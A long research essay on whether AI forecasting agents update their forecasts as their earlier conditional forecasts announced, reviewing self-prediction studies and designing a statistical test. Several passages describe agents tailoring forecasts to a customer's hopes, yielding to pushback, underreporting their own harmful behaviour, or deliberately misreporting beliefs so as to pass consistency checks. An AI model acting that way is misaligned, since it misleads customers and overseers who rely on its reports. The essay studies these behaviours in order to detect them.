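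The same agent can make both errors, moving its forecast too far after each article and still finishing too close to 50%. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, the forecast went down, up and down again, and at least one of those moves must have been too large.

The evidence on frontier agents is also becoming outdated. The models in *TimeSeek* were among the best available in late 2025, before bots caught up with the Metaculus professionals. *FutureSim* (May 2026) replays news in order while agents maintain forecasts on many questions. It found that the frontier agents of the time still didn't make the best use of their information, but it describes its scores as a lower bound because better tools and sources could improve them.

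Even if current agents change their forecasts too little after news, they may still change them as much as they said they would, if their conditional forecasts are equally cautious. People changed their minds less when they supposed a fact than when they learned it. An agent with the same habit could under-react to a high unemployment figure and still change its forecast more than it said it would.

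## Can models predict what they will do?

An agent that answers "70% if unemployment is high" is forecasting what a central bank will do, but its customers will also read the number as a forecast of the agent's own answer in May. That reading is right only if the agent can predict how it will respond to evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this ability on conditional forecasts of real events, but researchers have asked models to predict their own answers on other tasks. They have also checked whether the probabilities models state explain their decisions.

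### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict how they would respond to a prompt, without first reasoning in writing. For example, a model might predict the second character of its response, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The researchers then gave the model the prompt itself in a separate context and compared its response with the prediction.

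Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. A model could achieve this just by learning patterns in the examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

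| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable. Extra examples didn't remove the difference, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

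Models may predict their own behavior by self-simulation, working out the answer internally and then reporting the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive. A forecasting agent's answer in May comes after many searches and pages of reasoning, which it can't simulate in a single step. In March, it could write out how it would reason about a high unemployment figure, but it would still have to guess what the articles would say.

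The models also had no advantage in predicting themselves in the test most relevant to updating. Llama and GPT-4o both learned to predict fairly well whether Llama would change an answer after the question "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on the same Llama behaviour, was right 76.5%.

Later researchers have mostly disputed how much the main result shows. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that it is consistent with a model using information an outsider lacks, but argue that a model can simulate itself without representing its own internal states. An accurate simulation would still satisfy a customer, who needs the March forecast to match the May one. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, challenges the result more directly. Across 21 open models, a model's answers to questions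 about language predicted its own word probabilities no better than they would be expected to predict those of a very similar model. But these models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly without it.

### A theory of AI assistants in general

Newer models don't seem to be much better than older ones at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine sets of behaviour. For one set, they measured how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject when a user pushed back, then had the model predict those rates. The table shows how well several kinds of prediction correlated with what the models did.

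| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

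Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general. The outside model made significantly better use of a model's record than that model did itself. Frontier models described themselves no better than smaller models did, although a small advantage is within the margin of error.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder and colleagues got better results because a model computes a single answer in one pass, so training can teach it to report something about that answer. A rate across many situations doesn't appear in any one pass. A conditional forecast falls between the two, since it concerns one question but depends on a long process.

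They also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. A company that trained its agent to predict the agent's own updates could have the same problem.

Given these results, a small update gap is not enough to show self-knowledge. If two good agents both give a conditional forecast of 70% in March and a forecast of 68% in May, the small gaps may show only that the agents know the same things about central banks. To show self-knowledge, an agent's conditional forecast would have to predict its own later forecast better than the other agent's conditional forecast does.

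### Naming the change that would flip an answer

A customer might also ask how high unemployment would have to be for the agent to put a rate cut above 50%. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions of this kind. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. It then had to change those details so that its answer would be the opposite. There were only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers could get the model's answer for every one and find the smallest change that worked.

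When researchers asked for any change that would flip the answer, 97% of the suggestions on the income task did so in a fresh context, but many were far larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, a forecaster's statement that 15% unemployment would change its forecast is probably true but not very helpful.

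When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. A model that aims exactly at the boundary would fall short about half the time even if its guesses were unbiased. But Llama 3.3 70B succeeded only 15% of the time on house prices, which suggests that it systematically overestimated how much a small change would affect its answer. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the failures either, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama's failed suggestions failed with every wording.

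The models may not have been trying to predict their own behavior. The researchers found no explicit attempt at self-prediction in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices, and the model often wrote as if some other system would make the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. If forecasting agents have the same weakness, they will predict larger updates than they make, at least for evidence near a threshold.

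Free-form explanations look more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer if one or two details changed, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

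(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has provided 30% of the possible improvement. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Their own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that gave the same answer. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the advantage is small, and 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers on both sides were equal, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

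This suggests asking a forecasting agent for the reasons behind a conditional forecast as well as the number. If the agent writes that the bank will cut rates because the bank cares more about unemployment than inflation, a customer can better guess how the agent will respond to a report that covers both.

### Whether stated probabilities explain choices

An update gap compares two stated probabilities, so it matters only if those probabilities are related to how the agent acts. An agent could report 55% and still recommend the plan that makes sense at 70%.

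In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing an agent's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability accounts for the choices, two things should follow.

First, the stated probability should reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 of them with it. If the 30% reflected all that information, the disease should be equally common among those 20 and the other 80. If 12 of the 20 have it (60%) but only 18 of the 80 do (22.5%), the model's choices contain information that is missing from its stated probability. In statistical terms, the choice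 and the outcome should be independent, given the stated probability.

Second, as the stated chance of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient has the disease. This is the monotonicity test. Yamin and colleagues searched for any set of values that would fit a model's choices, rather than assuming how much weight it gives to missed diagnoses or false alarms. They proved that passing both tests is equivalent to behaving like some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities.

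The tests covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. The failures were small for the stronger models, where knowing the model's choice reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5–6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. On the monotonicity test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were compatible with choices that sometimes did not change as the probability rose.

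Noise may explain part of the first result. If a model's stated probability varies between runs, its choice is a second noisy measurement of the same belief, so it adds information even if the model isn't withholding anything. Passing both tests also doesn't prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, because a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported them could still pass.

In a follow-up, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give probabilities, ratings and decisions, such as bets at various odds. For the best models, a single number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, predicted most of the answers well. The model's stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power.

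In the same study, Smolin and Wilder had two models, a Gemma model and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent's March and May forecasts come from separate runs, so they may differ because the agent reasoned differently, even if it read the same things.

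A model can also act on its stated beliefs but update them badly. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose successive batches of experiments, for example to find a better protein. Another language model read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best design. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose. But the models overreacted to new results on every dataset where the researchers could measure this, most of all after the first batch.

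One of their measures compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average. In the rate-cut example, the expected squared movement is

0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.03

Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by the same 0.03, which was also the value of the unemployment figure. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points in each forecast would add 0.02 to the expected movement but leave the expected fall in uncertainty unchanged, so a perfectly rational agent would appear to over-react. Akke and colleagues corrected for such noise and still found over-reaction.

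Their test of whether actions matched beliefs was easier than Yamin and colleagues', because the beliefs came from the reasoning that led to the choice. A May forecast isn't connected that directly to what the agent wrote in March.

### Four causes of an update gap

Epistemic integrity is how closely a system's statements about its own beliefs, including how those beliefs would change, match how it reasons and acts. A gap between 70% and 55% could have at least four different causes, so it does not necessarily show a lack of epistemic integrity.

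The gap may just be noise in the agent's answers. If so, its size and direction will vary between pairs of runs, and it will shrink towards zero when we average many runs on each side. Each run needs new reasoning, because repeated answers from one piece of reasoning would miss about half the noise in Smolin and Wilder's data.

If the agent has poor self-knowledge, averaging won't remove the gap. We can test for this in March by giving fresh runs a realistic report of high unemployment. Suppose the agent keeps answering 70% when we ask what it would think after reading that report, but averages 55% when given the report. Then it has mispredicted its own response, and neither later news nor the passage of time can explain the gap. We would also expect an outside model that had studied the agent's past updates to predict the 55% better than the agent did.

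A third possibility is that the agent fitted its statement to the customer. It might promise a large update because the customer seems to hope for a rate cut, or because being willing to change its mind sounds good. To detect this, we can vary what the agent knows about the customer while keeping the evidence the same. If it answers 70% to a customer who wants a cut and 55% to one with no stated preference, the customer's preference has influenced the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar found a related bias in models, whose predictions of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general, though they couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

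The later forecast can also change under pressure, since the customer may object to the 70% in May and the agent may give way. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a useful standard: on average, a model should not defer to a challenge more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. A model that fails this test is probably responding to something other than the strength of its evidence.

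Finally, the agent may have had a good reason to depart from its conditional forecast, as in the mismatches that conditionalization allows. If the reason was extra news, we can add that news to the March question. If the agent then answers 55% to "if unemployment is 5.1% and the bank's governor has ruled out a cut", the news explains the gap. If the reason was a better argument, we can show the argument to fresh runs that have only the March evidence and see whether they move to 55% too. Over many questions, the revised forecasts should also be more accurate than the conditional ones. But we can't identify the cause from accuracy alone, because an agent that can't predict how it will update might still make better forecasts in May.

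### Whether to call it dishonesty

A persistent gap between an agent's predicted and actual updates is arguably a failure of honesty, as AI researchers use the word. Binder and colleagues describe a model as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs and its confidence in them, so a model can fail to be honest without intending to deceive. By that definition, an agent that regularly says it will go to 70% and then goes to 55% for no good reason is misreporting something about itself. The agent's good intentions also don't help the company that delayed its refinancing.

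But dishonesty usually means more than being wrong. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, and most of the evidence above suggests that models don't know how they will behave. For example, the models Akke and colleagues studied wrote about wanting to explore new options in 92% of reasoning traces, but for reasoning models without extra tools, the strength of that intention didn't predict how new or unusual their chosen experiments were. The researchers concluded that the models sincerely intended to explore but weren't good at it. Also, an agent that answers "70% if unemployment is high" may have been thinking only about the central bank, not making a claim about itself.

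It therefore seems better to treat a gap between what a model says it will do and what it does as an error, unless the stated forecast changes depending on who hears it. But if a vendor knows that its agent's 70% forecasts usually become 55% and keeps selling them without a warning, the vendor is misleading its customers, whatever the agent knows.

Treating agreement as proof of honesty would also reward an agent for repeating its earlier number, which guarantees perfect agreement. Models tend to do this when they can see that number. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, or no advice, and asked again. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see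 its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer.

An agent that finds its March forecast in its notes could likewise answer 70% in May, even if the governor has just ruled out a cut.

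## What a direct test has to do

A direct test would record an agent's conditional forecasts, wait for some of the conditions to come true (or supply the news), and compare the agent's new forecasts with the ones it had stated. No paper posted to arXiv in 2025 or 2026 seems to report such a test for language models, though a vendor may have run one privately or someone may have published one elsewhere. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews recent studies of how models update probabilities, and none of those is a direct test either. Imran and colleagues came close, but they used a model's other probabilities to calculate how far it should move, instead of asking the model how far it would move.

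McDiarmid's study of psychologists already has most of the design that a direct test needs. Language models are easier to test than people in one respect, because an agent in a new session has no access to its earlier answer and can therefore be tested in every condition.

### Four ways to deliver the same news

The test could run as follows:

1. Choose pairs of an outcome (Y) and a condition (X). An announcement on a known date should settle X, some time before Y resolves. The unemployment figure in May and the interest-rate decision in June fit well.
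2. In March, collect the prior forecast, the probability of X, and the conditional forecasts with and without X. Ask for each several times in separate runs, and save every article the agent reads.
3. Write X as one precise sentence, such as "The statistics office reports that unemployment was above 5% in April," and use the same sentence throughout.
4. Collect forecasts of Y in the four arms below, several times each.

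| Arm | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Suppose | The saved March articles, and an instruction to suppose X. This gives the stated conditional forecast. |
| Told | The same articles in a fresh session, and the information that X has happened |
| Reminded | The same as "told", plus the agent's own stated conditional forecast |
| Search | The question in May, after X has happened, with live search and no mention of X |

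Jhang's results show why the wording and answer format have to stay fixed. Jhang gave models a short description of a scene and a claim about it, then a sentence that made the claim more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, forecasts moved 2.0 to 8.9 points further with the "learned" wording. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, fewer answers landed at the ends of the scale, but forecasts also moved up to 13.7 points less in most set-ups. A tester who changed the wording or the format between March and May could create an update gap through that change alone.

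In a hypothetical example, the average forecast for the rate cut is 70% in the "suppose" arm, 66% when told, 69% when reminded and 55% after a search. The full update gap is "search" minus "suppose", or −15 points. Supposing X rather than being told it accounts for 4 of those points, because the agent had the same articles in both arms and only the status of X changed.

The other 11 points, between "told" and "search", come from what real news adds, namely the exact figure and other events since March, and from how well the agent searched. The agent's log will show whether it found the unemployment figure. *ALPHABET*, by Ye and colleagues, makes a similar division. It proves that an agent's expected excess loss over an ideal forecaster that had read the whole archive is the sum of the loss from what the agent failed to find (the information gap) and the loss from misjudging what it found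 (the reporting gap).

The 3-point difference between "told" and "reminded" measures the pull of the agent's earlier answer. *FutureSim* suggests that this pull can be strong. GPT-5.5 answered 31.2% of questions correctly when it forecast each one afresh the day before it resolved, but only 24.8% when it updated its forecasts over three months of news. Attention may explain some of that difference, since the fresh runs dealt with one question at a time. In another experiment, five agents started from the weakest agent's forecasts. None recovered enough to match the score for making no forecasts, even though they could see that their forecasts were scoring badly. So a small gap in the reminded arm may come with less accurate forecasts.

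The design also needs a placebo condition, a sentence with the same form as X but no useful content, such as "The statistics office publishes its report on the usual day." If supposing this moves the forecast from 40% to 44%, about 4 of the 30 points in the agent's announced move may come from the form of the question. ForecastBench-Sim used an empty condition in the same way. The tester should also run the placebo in the told arm, because being told anything might move a forecast.

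The other control is a second model, which reads the March articles and predicts what the first model will answer once it is told X. This tests whether the first model has any information about itself that an outsider lacks.

### Measuring the gap

A plain average of update gaps can hide a consistent error, because an agent that always moves half as far as it announced will end up too low after good news and too high after bad news. The mean signed gap should therefore count each gap as negative when the agent falls short of its announced move and positive when it overshoots, whichever way it was moving. Here are four cases, the last three invented for the purpose:

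| | Prior | Stated | After X | Signed gap (points) | Announced move (log-odds) | Actual move (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | 40% | 70% | 55% | −15 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Merger approved | 20% | 50% | 35% | −15 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Strike ends | 60% | 30% | 40% | −10 | −1.25 | −0.81 |
| Bill passes | 50% | 60% | 70% | +10 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The mean signed gap is −7.5 points. Without the change of sign for the strike, it would have been only −2.5.

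The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, is 12.5 points. If each forecast is a single run with a standard deviation of 8 points, two runs of the same question differ by 9.0 points on average from noise alone. Subtracting 9.0 from 12.5 leaves 3.5 points, which understates the real gaps because noise shrinks some of them and enlarges others. Subtracting squared gaps gives a better estimate. The mean squared gap is 162.5, of which noise contributes 2 × 8² = 128, and the square root of the remaining 34.5 is a typical real gap of about 6 points.

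The third measure is the slope of actual moves on announced moves, in log-odds:

slope = Σ (announced × actual) / Σ (announced²) = 3.18 / 5.23 = 0.61

Overall, the agent moved about 61% as far as it had said it would. The fitted line goes through zero so that the result doesn't depend on whether the question was about a rate cut or no rate cut.

Noise in the forecasts also lowers the slope. Near 50%, a standard deviation of 8 points is about 0.32 in log-odds. If announced moves have a typical size of 0.8, and the tester uses separate runs of the prior for the announced and actual moves, an agent that updated exactly as it announced would show a slope of only about 0.76. Averaging five runs for each number raises this to 0.94. The tester can estimate the remaining error from the repeated runs and correct for it, as Akke and colleagues did for noise in their measures. The tester should also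 use different runs to decide the direction of each announced move and to measure the gap. Otherwise, a conditional forecast that happened to be too high will look like a large announced move that the agent failed to complete.

We need the outcomes to judge whether the agent, with its slope of 0.61, should have moved further. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, describe a suitable measure. They showed models the results of biological experiments one at a time and asked after each how likely a hypothesis was. They then compared the size of each update with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 on their measure means that updates were the right size on average. A slope below 1 means that they were too large, as the models' updates tended to be.

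If our agent had a slope of 1 on Igoe and colleagues' measure, that would mean its actual updates were the right size and its announced updates were too large. A slope of about 1.6 would mean that it should have updated by as much as it announced. Estimating this slope takes many more questions, since each question provides only a yes-or-no outcome.

### How many conditions it takes

The four cases above prove nothing, because noise alone gives their mean signed gap a standard error of 5.7 points. To plan a real test, we need to know how much an agent's forecasts vary between runs. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues ran FutureSearch's agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, eight times on each of 200 questions. The standard deviation of its forecasts for a question averaged 0.08.

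Two single runs then differ with a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2 = 0.113. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of 3 points (0.03) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of conditions that must come true is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.113² / 0.03² ≈ 112

If a quarter of conditions come true, the tester has to collect forecasts for about 450 pairs in March.

The 0.08 is an imperfect estimate of the noise for three reasons. Liptay and colleagues chose the 200 questions partly because another model's forecasts had varied a lot on them, so ordinary questions may be less noisy. It's also unclear whether the figure covers all 200 questions or only the 38% on which the agent's forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, because they mention it in a remark about that 38%. Finally, 0.08 is an average standard deviation, but the formula needs the average variance, which is larger than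 0.08 squared. If half the questions had a standard deviation of 0.04 and half 0.12, the mean would still be 0.08, but the test would need 140 conditions instead of 112.

The calculation also assumes that gaps differ only because of noise. In the earlier example, the exact unemployment figure alone moved the gap to −15 or +10 points, a standard deviation of about 12. With that much real variation on every question, the test needs about 243 conditions. Averaging more runs reduces only the noise, so it is a poor substitute for adding questions. Five runs on each side would lower the number of conditions needed from 243 to about 153, whereas without the real variation they would lower it from 112 to 23.

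The questions also aren't independent, because one event, such as a presidential election, can affect the answers to many questions in a benchmark (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). If the conditions come in groups of ten, each depending on a single announcement, and the gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs 3.7 times as many conditions as if they were independent, or about 414.

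The share of conditions that come true is also a guess. Of the 150 markets in Lee and colleagues' *TimeSeek*, 27% resolved to "yes". In the larger set of Polymarket questions in Ye, Dineen and colleagues' *Hindcast* (2026), 17% did. At these rates, the test would need about 415 and 670 pairs, respectively.

A pair is still useful if X doesn't happen, because the agent's other conditional forecast then becomes testable. In the rate-cut example, this is the 30% it gave for low unemployment. The announced move there was only 10 points, though, so an agent that moves half as far as it says would leave a gap of 5 points instead of 15. Only the search arm requires the condition to be true. The agent can't search in the told and reminded arms, so the tester can tell it that unemployment is above 5% whatever the real figure was.

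The test is probably affordable. It would take about 10,700 runs before the controls, with five runs for each of the four March forecasts on 450 pairs and five for each of the other three arms on the 112 that come true. Liptay and colleagues estimate that a run costs $0.15 to $0.50, so the total would be at most about $5,300. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues spent an average of $5.85 on each GPT-5.5 forecast made without notes, which would bring the total to about $62,000.

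### What could spoil the result

#### Leaks

Search engines' date filters often fail in pastcasts, as *ForecastGym* showed. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found major information from after the cutoff in the results for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. When Paleka and Goel's team searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently in the results, though it became world-famous only during the pandemic.

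The question itself can be a clue to the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer isn't yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Writing conditions from old news reports creates a similar problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. A model might guess that a very specific condition came true just because someone asked about it.

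In a test of updating, leaks would usually make the agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that knows the bank cut rates, for example, will answer close to 100% in every arm.

A tester can check directly for leaked knowledge. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which is about models that read central-bank statements, describes probes that contain only a date and a question about an outcome the model could have learned only from later text. The same probe would work for X, but the outcomes must vary. If unemployment was above 5% all year, a model that answers "above 5%" for every month may have memorized the year's figures or may just be guessing.

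Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn against relying on developers' stated training cutoffs and recommend leaving a margin of a few months or using only events after the model's release. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from their test on events from late 2025 because there were signs that its training data contained the answers. FutureSearch ran several checks on Opus 5, whose stated cutoff was close to the dates of the test questions, and found no contamination.

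#### Conditions that come true

The conditions that come true tend to be the ones the agent thought likely, and likely events usually cause smaller changes of forecast. Suppose half the conditions in a test have a 5% chance and half have a 45% chance. If those chances are right, nine-tenths of the conditions that come true will be from the likelier half. The average gap will then mostly reflect how the agent handles expected news, though a company may care most about surprises. The tester can report results separately by the agent's probability for X, or give more weight to the rarer conditions, which makes the margin of error larger.

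Existing datasets can add selection effects. The *Hindcast* test set contains 216 markets, chosen because Reddit posts from before the market closed strongly supported the answer that turned out to be right. This selection makes sense for testing whether an agent can find good evidence, but in a test of updating it would exclude most of the cases where the evidence was misleading and the agent was right to move less than it had said.

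#### Other news

Other events between March and May, such as a speech by the bank's governor or a war that pushes up oil prices, may also change the forecast. The simplest remedy is to ask for the conditional forecast again the day before the unemployment figure comes out, so that the tester can compare forecasts made two days apart instead of two months. If the agent's answer has fallen from 70% to 62% by that day, 8 points of the gap have nothing to do with X.

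It also helps to pick dates when little else is happening. By default, *Forecast-Dojo* favours dates when the market price moved a lot or the news was heavy, because its purpose is to give agents something to learn. But a tester could adjust its schedule to use quieter dates.

#### A different model in May

FutureSearch notes that a vendor could make small changes to a model without changing its name, though the company has never seen later information leak into a model this way. In a live test, such a change would mean that different forecasters made the March and May forecasts. To check for this, the tester can rerun the saved March prompts and articles in May. If the average answer is the same, a change of model can't explain the gap. The tester can avoid the problem by saving a copy of an open-weight model, but most of the strongest agents run on models that only their developers can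 copy.

### Live, replayed or simulated

| Setting | Time needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live events | Months | Nobody knows the answers | The model, its tools and other news can all change |
| Replayed past events | Hours or days | The tester can repeat every run | The agent may know what happened |
| Simulated world | Minutes to hours | The tester can make X happen | A game may not resemble real news |

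A replay is probably the best place to start, and *Forecast-Dojo*, with 1,568 Polymarket questions, has most of what it needs. Its fresh runs already cover the search arm, and its runs with a notebook are close to the reminded arm. A tester would have to add the conditions, the stated forecasts and the told arm. FutureSearch's collection for Liptay and colleagues' test is larger per question, with about 10,000 saved web pages each. Those pages come from around the time of the question, so the collection could support "suppose", "told" and "reminded" but has no later news for the agent to search.

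Simulations, unlike the other two, could show whether an agent was right to depart from the forecast it said it would make, even on a single question. Lee and colleagues, who built ForecastBench-Sim, suggest replaying the same saved game many times with different random events to measure how often Y happens from that position. They also propose, as future work, giving models a series of reports. With both additions, a tester could compare the agent's stated forecast and its later one with the true probability. If the agent said it would move to 70% but moved to 55%, and Y then happened in 550 of 1,000 replays, we would know that the later forecast was better.
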